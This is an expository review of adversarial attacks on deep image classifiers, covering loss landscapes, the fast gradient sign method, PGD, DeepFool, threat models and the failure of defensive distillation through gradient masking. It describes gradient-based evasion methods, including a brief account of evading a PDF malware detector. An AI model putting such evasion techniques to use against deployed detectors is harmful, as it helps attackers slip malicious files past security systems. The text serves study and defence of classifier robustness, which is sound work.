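# Gradients and loss landscapes in attacks on deep learning classifiers, and why hiding the gradient does not protect them

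## What a classifier's loss landscape is

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The most accurate ones are deep neural networks, which are chains of simple functions called layers. The layers' numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. Researchers have known since 2013 that someone who knows the network can take a picture it classifies correctly and change the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice to make the network misclassify it. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example.

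Random changes of that size almost never fool the classifier, but changes chosen with calculus usually do. Attackers apply calculus to the loss, a number that measures how bad the classifier's output is for a given picture. One can imagine the loss as the height of the ground over a map of all possible pictures. The slope of the ground shows which way to change the pixels. Much of the work on defence has tried to flatten this ground or, with far less success, to hide its slope.

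Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so its "map" has 3,072 dimensions.

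### From pixels to a loss

Write $x$ for the list of pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, and these scores $z_1,\dots,z_C$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_k$. If the true class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$. The loss is 0 when the network gives the true class probability 1 and about 0.69 when it gives it probability 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

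Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule, starting at the loss and working back one layer at a time. The derivative with respect to the logits is $p_k - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for each of the others. At each layer, backpropagation computes the derivative with respect to that layer's weights and the derivative with respect to its input, which it uses to continue to the layer before. The first layer's input is the image, so one more step of the same calculation gives $\nabla_x L$, the input gradient. For CIFAR-10, this gradient is 3,072 numbers, each the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Ordinary training doesn't use the input gradient, but an attacker can use it to change the image in a way that raises the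 loss.

A model with two inputs, two classes and no hidden layers is small enough to work by hand. Let

$$z_1 = 3x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$$

and take the input $(0.8,\ 0.4)$, whose true class is 1. The logits are 2.0 and 1.6, the probabilities 0.599 and 0.401, and the loss 0.513. The model is right, narrowly. The derivatives with respect to the logits are −0.401 and 0.401, and multiplying back through the weights gives

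$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = 3(-0.401) + 1(0.401) = -0.80, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} = -1(-0.401) + 2(0.401) = 1.20$$

So the loss rises if $x_1$ goes down and $x_2$ goes up. An attacker who may change each input by up to 0.1 moves to $(0.7,\ 0.5)$, where the logits are 1.6 and 1.7. The loss is now 0.744 and the model predicts class 2. This attack is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input by the full amount allowed, in the direction of the gradient's sign. The other three ways to move both inputs by exactly 0.1 leave the prediction at class 1.

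The gradient alone predicts that this step raises the loss by 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.20. The actual rise is 0.23. Most of the difference is curvature, meaning that the gradient itself changes as the input moves. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the geometry of these networks, write the loss near $x$ as

$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + r^T \nabla_x \ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^T H r$$

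where $r$ is the change and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of $H$ measure the curvature along particular directions. In the toy model they are about 3.1 and 0: the loss bends along the one direction that changes the gap between the logits most quickly, and at right angles to it the loss does not change at all. Trained image networks are not so different. Most of their eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are large, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues link those few to the directions in which attacks succeed.

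### The same loss, seen from the weights

The loss depends on both the picture and the weights, and the literature uses "loss landscape" for two different things. It can mean how the loss varies as an attacker changes the picture while the weights stay fixed, or how it varies with the weights over a fixed set of pictures, which is what researchers look at when they study training. The second is better called the weight landscape. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) made the best-known images of it in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They found that networks that classify new pictures well tend to sit in wide, flat valleys.

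That flatness gives an attacker little information. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and roughly 90% accuracy on clean pictures, one trained normally and the other on adversarial examples. Both lay in wide, flat valleys of their weight landscapes, with no obvious difference between them. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, the normally trained network's accuracy fell to 0.0% and the other's to 44.71%. Plots of the loss over inputs did show a difference. The loss surface around the pictures was a small, steep-sided hollow for the normally trained network and broad and level for the other. This is one pair of networks compared by eye, so it can't establish that the shape of the input landscape predicts robustness in general. But it does show that networks with similar-looking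 weight landscapes can differ by about 45 points in accuracy under attack.

The two landscapes also differ in their units. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. A step of a given size in weight space therefore has no fixed meaning, and Li and colleagues had to rescale their axes before comparing networks. Pixels have a fixed scale, so a step of 8/255 is the same change to the picture for every network.

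### Drawing a slice

Nobody can plot a function of 3,072 variables. The usual substitute is a two-dimensional slice: choose a picture $x$ and two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, each a list of 3,072 numbers, and plot

$$f(\alpha,\beta) = L(x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2,\ y)$$

for a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The centre is the original picture, and every other point is that picture plus some mixture of two patterns.

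How a slice looks depends on the directions chosen for it. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions are nearly at right angles. Li and colleagues give the expected cosine between them as about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.014 for $n$ = 3,072. The loss therefore climbs about 1.4% as fast along a random direction as along the gradient, and a slice along two random directions will look flat even where the loss rises steeply just outside it. Yu and colleagues plotted both kinds of slice and found that the nearest wrong answer was far away when the axes were random, but within a single step out of 255 when one axis followed an attack's direction.

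A random slice can also hide steep directions, because the curvatures it shows are weighted averages of the true ones. If 10 of the 3,072 directions had curvature 100 and the rest were flat, the average would be 0.33 and the plot would look almost flat. Li and colleagues checked their plots of the weight landscape by computing the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian, and found no major dips that the plots had missed. But their check compared negative curvature with positive, so it would not flag a few steep upward bends, which are what an attacker wants in the input landscape.

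Cross-entropy also leaves large parts of the plot blank, because the loss is almost exactly zero where the network is very confident in the true class. Yu and colleagues avoided this by plotting the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. This difference is positive where the prediction is correct and crosses zero at the decision boundary, the surface on which the predicted label changes.

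A plot of the loss landscape is more informative when one axis follows the input gradient, and most careful plots do this. Such a plot still shows only one of very many planes. If the gradient does not lead to nearby adversarial examples, a condition called gradient masking, the plot will make the loss look smooth and the input look safe for the same reason that gradient-based attacks fail.

### What the attacker may do

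A claim that a classifier is robust is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls for a threat model that states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), which is harder.

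Capability is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm no single pixel value may move by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. In the toy model the smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.08 per input by the first measure and 0.111 in length by the second. An untargeted attack under a budget is then an optimisation problem,

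$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\ y)$$

and an attack is any method of solving it approximately.

A white-box attacker has the model, its weights and the details of any defence, while a black-box attacker can only query the model or attack a similar one. Carlini and colleagues insist on the white-box case because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that resists white-box attackers also resists black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

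Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that small per-pixel changes are a poor model of what criminals do. They argue that ℓp budgets at least make the problem well defined, and that any classifier failing within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Why 8/255

The most common test allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Stored pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may move by 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values move that far, the change has Euclidean length 1.74.

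Some limit is necessary. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same flat grey, leaving a classifier no way to tell them apart. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, make this point against an earlier evaluation that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Their budgets were 8/255 of the range on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, where black strokes on white leave more room. (At 0.3, a single gradient step cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.) They published their networks and invited attacks, and testing new attacks on those networks became common practice. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then fixed 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 section of a public leaderboard, with 4/255 for ImageNet and an alternative ℓ2 budget of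 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They took these thresholds from earlier work, reasoning that changes this small should not alter the true label. The 8/255 budget is therefore partly a judgement about human vision and partly a convention, which is worth keeping because it makes a decade of results comparable.

The judgement about vision is not quite right. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the images that fooled their most robust network and estimated that humans would classify only about 90% of the attacked test set correctly. In the other 10%, the attack had changed the image so much that it no longer fitted its label (people did not see a horse in an image labelled "horse", for instance). The human study was small, but if the estimate is near the truth, 100% accuracy is the wrong target at this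 attack budget.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because they are easy to detect. AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard bundle of four attacks, fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier every time, but a simple detector based on spatial frequencies missed only 0.33% of its pictures. The same detector missed over 40% of the pictures from two attacks designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. The complaint about realism is fair, but the case for detectors is weaker because none of the attacks in the experiment was designed to evade one.

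### Robust accuracy, and why failed attacks prove little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. People want to know the share it gets right under every allowed change, but computing this exactly is infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Tests instead report an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower.

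The bound depends on the attack used, as a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues shows. The network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single gradient step at 8/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns to the allowed region after each, lowered it to 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. The single-step result therefore overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

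The same caution applies to the current record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at this budget. The best has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

Robustness means that no allowed change to a picture fools the classifier, so a single adversarial example, found by any method, disproves it for that picture even if other attacks failed. An attack can fail because the picture is safe, but also because the step size was wrong, the attack stopped too early, or the gradient pointed in a useless direction. In their evaluation guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason, and observe that attacks very often fail because of correctable mistakes in how they were applied. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, a 2021 paper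 on debugging such evaluations, counts 13 defences published after those guidelines whose evaluations still overstated their robustness.

Trying more inputs at random doesn't help much either. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. In the toy model, three of the four ways to move both inputs by 0.1 leave the answer unchanged, so someone who tried only those three would wrongly report perfect robustness at that budget. Those four moves are the corners of the region of allowed changes, and for a CIFAR-10 picture that region has $2^{3072}$ corners. The only ways to determine whether the model is robust there are to find a corner, or a point between corners, that changes the answer, or to prove that none exists.

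## The first gradient attacks and the linear explanation, 2013–2016

### Evading a malware detector

Gradients make the search for such a point practical. Earlier work on evading classifiers dealt with linear and closely related ones. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) gave a method for any classifier whose score has a derivative. They were concerned with spam and malware, where an attacker supplies the input. The classifier computes a score $g(x)$, high for malicious inputs and low for legitimate ones, and the attacker tries to lower it while staying within a fixed distance of the original input. The algorithm takes a short step down the gradient of $g$, returns to the edge of the allowed region if the step went outside it, and repeats until the score stops falling.

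Plain descent has a weakness. Training shapes $g$ only where there are training examples, and far from them the score can take almost any value. The descent may end on a flat stretch where the classifier still answers "malicious". Biggio and colleagues therefore minimised

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are known legitimate examples and $k$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$. The sum estimates how densely legitimate examples lie around $x$, $h$ sets how far each one's influence reaches, and $\lambda$ sets how much the density counts. On MNIST, they made a classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. With $\lambda = 0$ the altered digit hardly resembled a 7, and with $\lambda = 10$ it became a visible mixture of the two.

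Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them may corrupt the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always evaded a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far from both as possible.

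Neural networks looked much harder to evade because their gradients were often too small for the attack to follow, an early case of gradient masking. A sigmoid function squeezes the network's score $g$ between 0 and 1, and the chain rule then puts a factor $g(1-g)$ in front of every derivative. At a score of 0.9999 that factor is about 0.0001, so for many files the descent could not start. The density term gave the search a direction to follow, and the attack then succeeded much more often, which showed that the evasive files had been reachable all along.

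### The smallest change that fools a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that gives a picture a chosen wrong label $l$. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised

$$c\,|r| + L(x+r,\ l)$$

with all pixels kept between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small, the second makes the network prefer $l$, and a search over $c$ finds a balance at which the label just changes. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from the gradients at successive steps.

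The search succeeded on every picture tested, including pictures for AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, and the changes were hard to see. Tests with random noise had not revealed this weakness. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%.

The altered pictures also fooled other networks, so their effect was not an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the test digits altered to fool the first, modestly more than the 2.4% for digits with noise of the same size. When they enlarged the same changes from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise.

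"Intriguing properties of neural networks" speculates that adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets". These are so improbable that a test set never contains one, but so dense that there is one near every picture, much as there are rational numbers near every real number. The paper also calculates an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The product of the eight bounds is about 790,000, so a tiny change to a picture could have a large effect on the output, but an upper bound can't show that it does. Neither the pockets nor the bounds explain why training would produce adversarial examples, or why two networks would have them in the same places.

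### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks fail because they are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, but small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output.

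Suppose a score is $w \cdot x$, with 3,072 inputs as in a CIFAR-10 picture, weights that all have size 0.01, and a budget of 8/255 per input. If every input moves by the full budget in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical movement is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

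The aligned step changes the score by $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as much as the random step. If the score is the difference between two logits, the aligned step changes the odds between the two classes by a factor of 2.6, and the random step changes them by less than 2%.

The fast gradient sign method, which fooled the toy model, applies this reasoning to a whole network by treating the loss as linear across the allowed region. Write $g_i$ for the gradient at input $i$ and $\delta_i$ for the change to that input. The predicted rise in the loss is $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Each term depends on one input only, and with $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ it can't exceed $\varepsilon|g_i|$, which it reaches when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The best step is therefore

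$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The attack moves an input coordinate with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient, because an ℓ∞ budget limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. (Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step is proportional to the gradient itself.) The attack needs one pass of backpropagation, while L-BFGS needs many. It is exact for a linear two-class model and an approximation for deeper models.

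On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, had an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not help, since an attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%. The error rate of a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Perturbations of this size are large, but people can still read the digits.

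The success of one long straight step suggests that the loss does not twist sharply between the picture and the error. Goodfellow and colleagues also followed the line beyond the step and found that the logits changed in nearly straight segments and that wrong labels held over wide ranges, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The linear explanation also suggests why attacks transfer, since networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights. When the maxout network and the linear softmax classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds only near stored patterns. The radial basis function network still made errors on 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those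 errors was 1.2%.

### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

The fast gradient sign method changes a picture by the full amount allowed, even when a smaller change would fool the classifier. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used the same linear approximation to estimate how far a picture lies from the decision boundary.

Take two classes and a score $f$ whose sign gives the label. If $f$ is linear with weights $w$, the distance to the boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$ and the shortest route runs along $w$. The toy model's distance of 0.111 comes from this formula: the difference between its logits, $2x_1 - 3x_2$, equals 0.4 at $(0.8,\ 0.4)$, and the gradient of that difference has length $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$. For a curved $f$, DeepFool replaces the function with its tangent at the current point, steps to where the tangent reaches zero, and starts again from there:

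$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

Each step has length $|f|/\|\nabla f\|$. The loop stops when the label changes, and the algorithm then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. With more than two classes, the algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class at each step and moves toward the nearest one.

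On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the picture's length when the picture is treated as one long vector, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took about a second per picture and L-BFGS over 50. The comparison puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage because it had to use one ε for all pictures, large enough to fool 90% of them, and because it is designed to keep the ℓ∞ change small. Measured by ℓ∞, its changes on the same network were about three times as large as DeepFool's, rather than five times.

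DeepFool usually finished in fewer than three steps. This is decent evidence for the linear view over short distances, because a tangent approximates a function well only where the function is nearly straight. But the algorithm is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not claim that it finds the shortest path to the boundary. It gives an upper bound on that distance, and a misleading gradient would make the bound too large. They also showed that a crude attack can make a network look more robust than it is. After they trained a network on fast-gradient examples, the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the gain in robustness and missed an initial drop that DeepFool detected.

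### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the dimension argument because the score $w\cdot x$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs, just as the attack's effect $w\cdot\delta$ does, if weights and pixels keep the same typical values. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The changes needed to fool them on 99% of test digits had a length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

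The experiment isn't decisive, because enlarging a picture by interpolation adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours. The algebraic objection is still fair. High dimension explains why an aligned change affects the output more than a random one of the same size, but not why an aligned change too small to see should outweigh the visible difference between two classes.

They also showed that linearity isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples, by building a linear problem that has none. The left half of every picture is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient has to turn the right half past mid-grey to change the label, which anyone can see.

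Their own explanation is that real pictures occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, so a boundary can separate the classes correctly on the sheet yet tilt so far that it passes very close to every picture. In one of their examples, the standard deviation of the data is a thousand times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the thin direction changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data. If the class averages differ only in the wide direction, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to them.

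Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for the tilt. They trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every detail of its training data. With strong regularisation, the weights pointed within about 4° of the line from the average 3 to the average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle was 83°, the error rate on new digits was above its minimum, and the changes that fooled the classifier were smaller and looked like noise. They suggested that deep networks have the same fault in a non-linear form, but said they did not know how to regularise them to remove it.

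### Predictive but brittle features

If the tilt comes from overfitting, the directions it exploits should be useless on new pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that they are useful. In their terms, a feature is any function $f$ of the picture, shifted to have a mean of zero. With labels $y = \pm 1$, it is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$, and it is robust if

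$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

where δ ranges over the changes the attacker may make. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust: it helps on clean pictures, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

The main experiment altered each CIFAR-10 training picture, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled the picture as that class. To a person, the whole resulting training set looks mislabelled. When the targets were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

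Some visible information might still have leaked into the random version. To avoid this, a second version always uses the next class in the list as the target, so every cat is labeled "deer". A network that learned from what people see would now call cats deer and fail the test. The new network still scored 43.7%. It must have learned about deer from the tiny changes, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of deer.

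A small calculation connects this account with boundary tilting. Suppose the two classes have averages of ±1 on one feature, with a standard deviation of 1, and ±0.1 on an independent second feature, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each feature alone classifies 84% of examples correctly. For normally distributed data, the best linear classifier divides each average by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Compared with using the first feature alone, this classifier raises accuracy to 92%, but it also tilts the boundary by 84° and cuts its distance from the class averages from 1 to 0.2. Tanay and Griffin described this kind of tilt, along a direction in which the data hardly vary, but here it improves accuracy on new data. They had allowed for such cases and guessed that deep networks were not among them, whereas the relabelling experiment suggests that they largely are.

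For the same model, with two normally distributed classes, Ilyas and colleagues prove that training on adversarial examples has the same effect as adding variance in every direction, which shrinks the weight on the narrow feature most. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) start from boundary tilting and similarly conjecture that such training removes the tilt along directions of low variance.

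### What later evidence favours

The linear explanation has held up better as an account of how attacks work than of why networks are vulnerable. It explains why one gradient step can do much more damage than random noise. But Ilyas and colleagues note that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and that classifiers that are less linear have not proved more robust. The loss also curves within the perturbation budget, so PGD finds errors that a single step misses.

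The relabelling experiment is the best evidence so far about what causes adversarial examples. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and the new networks could again classify ordinary pictures.

A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well in later tests. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Its robust accuracy was 48.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures. When Crawford and colleagues tested such a network at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features, so the experiment can't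 show that removing those features from the data is enough to make a network robust.

Some adversarial examples don't use such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, citing Preetum Nakkiran, who had constructed examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs" and tried to measure how common they are. For each network under attack, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and checked whether an altered picture also changed the copies' average output. If it did, they attributed the attack's success to a feature of the data. Otherwise, they attributed it to a quirk of that one network.

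For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets were bugs, while most at larger budgets used features of the data. The bugs were fragile. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, whereas examples built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the true label. Training that seeks flat regions of the weight landscape protected against the bugs in particular. The older idea of irregular blind spots therefore still has a role, but a smaller one. The split between bugs and features is rough because the copies share an architecture and a training set with the attacked network. A flaw common to all such networks would count as a feature of the data, so the measure may understate how many adversarial examples are bugs.

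## Defensive distillation and the discovery of gradient masking, 2015–2017

Every attack described so far follows the input gradient, so an obvious defence is to make that gradient small. One early attempt, the deep contractive network, added a penalty on the network's derivatives to its training loss. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) report in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that this made networks harder to attack but greatly reduced their capacity to learn. For about eight months, defensive distillation appeared to make gradients small with almost no loss of accuracy.

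### Training on soft labels

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network, by training a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence. It relies on a softmax with an extra setting, the temperature $T$:

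$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_c e^{z_c/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. With two classes and logits of 10 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.99995 at $T = 1$, 0.73 at $T = 10$ and 0.52 at $T = 100$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
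2. Run the teacher on every training picture at the same temperature and record its probabilities, called soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design, the student, on the same pictures with the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the student's temperature back to 1 and deploy it.

A soft label might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to keep the student from fitting its training pictures too closely. They acknowledged that a perfectly trained student would reproduce the teacher, and that any benefit must therefore come from imperfect training.

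They also argued directly that the gradient should shrink. The derivative of a class probability with respect to pixel $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

and they concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every such derivative smaller. This isn't true in general, because the probabilities depend on $T$ as well. With two classes, the derivative is the slope of the logit gap multiplied by $p_1p_2/T$. For a gap of 10, that factor is 0.000045 at $T = 1$ and 0.020 at $T = 10$, over 400 times larger.

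The other difficulty is that the deployed student runs at $T = 1$, where dividing by $T$ has no effect. Papernot and colleagues supposed that the reduced sensitivity would stay "encoded in the weights", and said this needed further analysis.

Defensive distillation appeared to work very well in tests. The test attack was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels, choosing the ones whose derivatives most favour a target class. It could change up to 112 pixels and was tried 900 times on each network. Distillation at $T = 100$ lowered the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Higher temperatures gave more protection. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 67% of the time at $T = 5$ and 18% at $T = 20$. Papernot and McDaniel (2016),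 in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tried the fast gradient sign method on MNIST with ε = 0.3. Distillation lowered its success rate from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation raised the average share of pixels the attack had to change on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%, which they presented as a large gain in robustness. But the attack could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so the new average probably reflects that limit more than the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

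### How the gradient vanished

Training at temperature $T$ fits the scaled logits $z/T$ to the labels, so the student learns logits $z$ about $T$ times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

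When the temperature returns to 1, these large logits are no longer scaled down, so the softmax saturates and gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. A logit gap of 10 becomes a gap of 1,000, and the other class's probability falls from $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, to $e^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-434}$. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero.

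When the probabilities round to 1 and 0, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits ($p_k - 1$ for the true class, $p_k$ for the others) are all exactly zero, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero at every pixel. This happens when the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than about 104.

The 2015 results already showed signs of saturation. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, and at $T = 100$ the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother model. Judging by their confidence figures, the network distilled at $T = 20$ also averaged about 99.6% confidence when it was right. Biggio and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2013, when a saturated sigmoid stopped their attack on a malware detector.

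None of this needs to move the decision boundary, since multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the largest one the largest. An example with a single input shows what happens to the loss. Suppose the picture sits at $x = 0$ and the logit gap is $10 - 100x$, so the label changes at $x = 0.10$. Treat distillation at $T = 100$ as multiplying the gap by 100, and compute everything in 32-bit arithmetic:

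| Position | Gap, ordinary | Loss | Slope of loss | Gap, distilled | Loss | Slope of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the picture) | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.67 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 0.13 | 12 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 (the boundary) | 0 | 0.69 | 50 | 0 | 0.69 | 5,000 |
| 0.11 | −1 | 1.31 | 73 | −100 | 100 | 10,000 |

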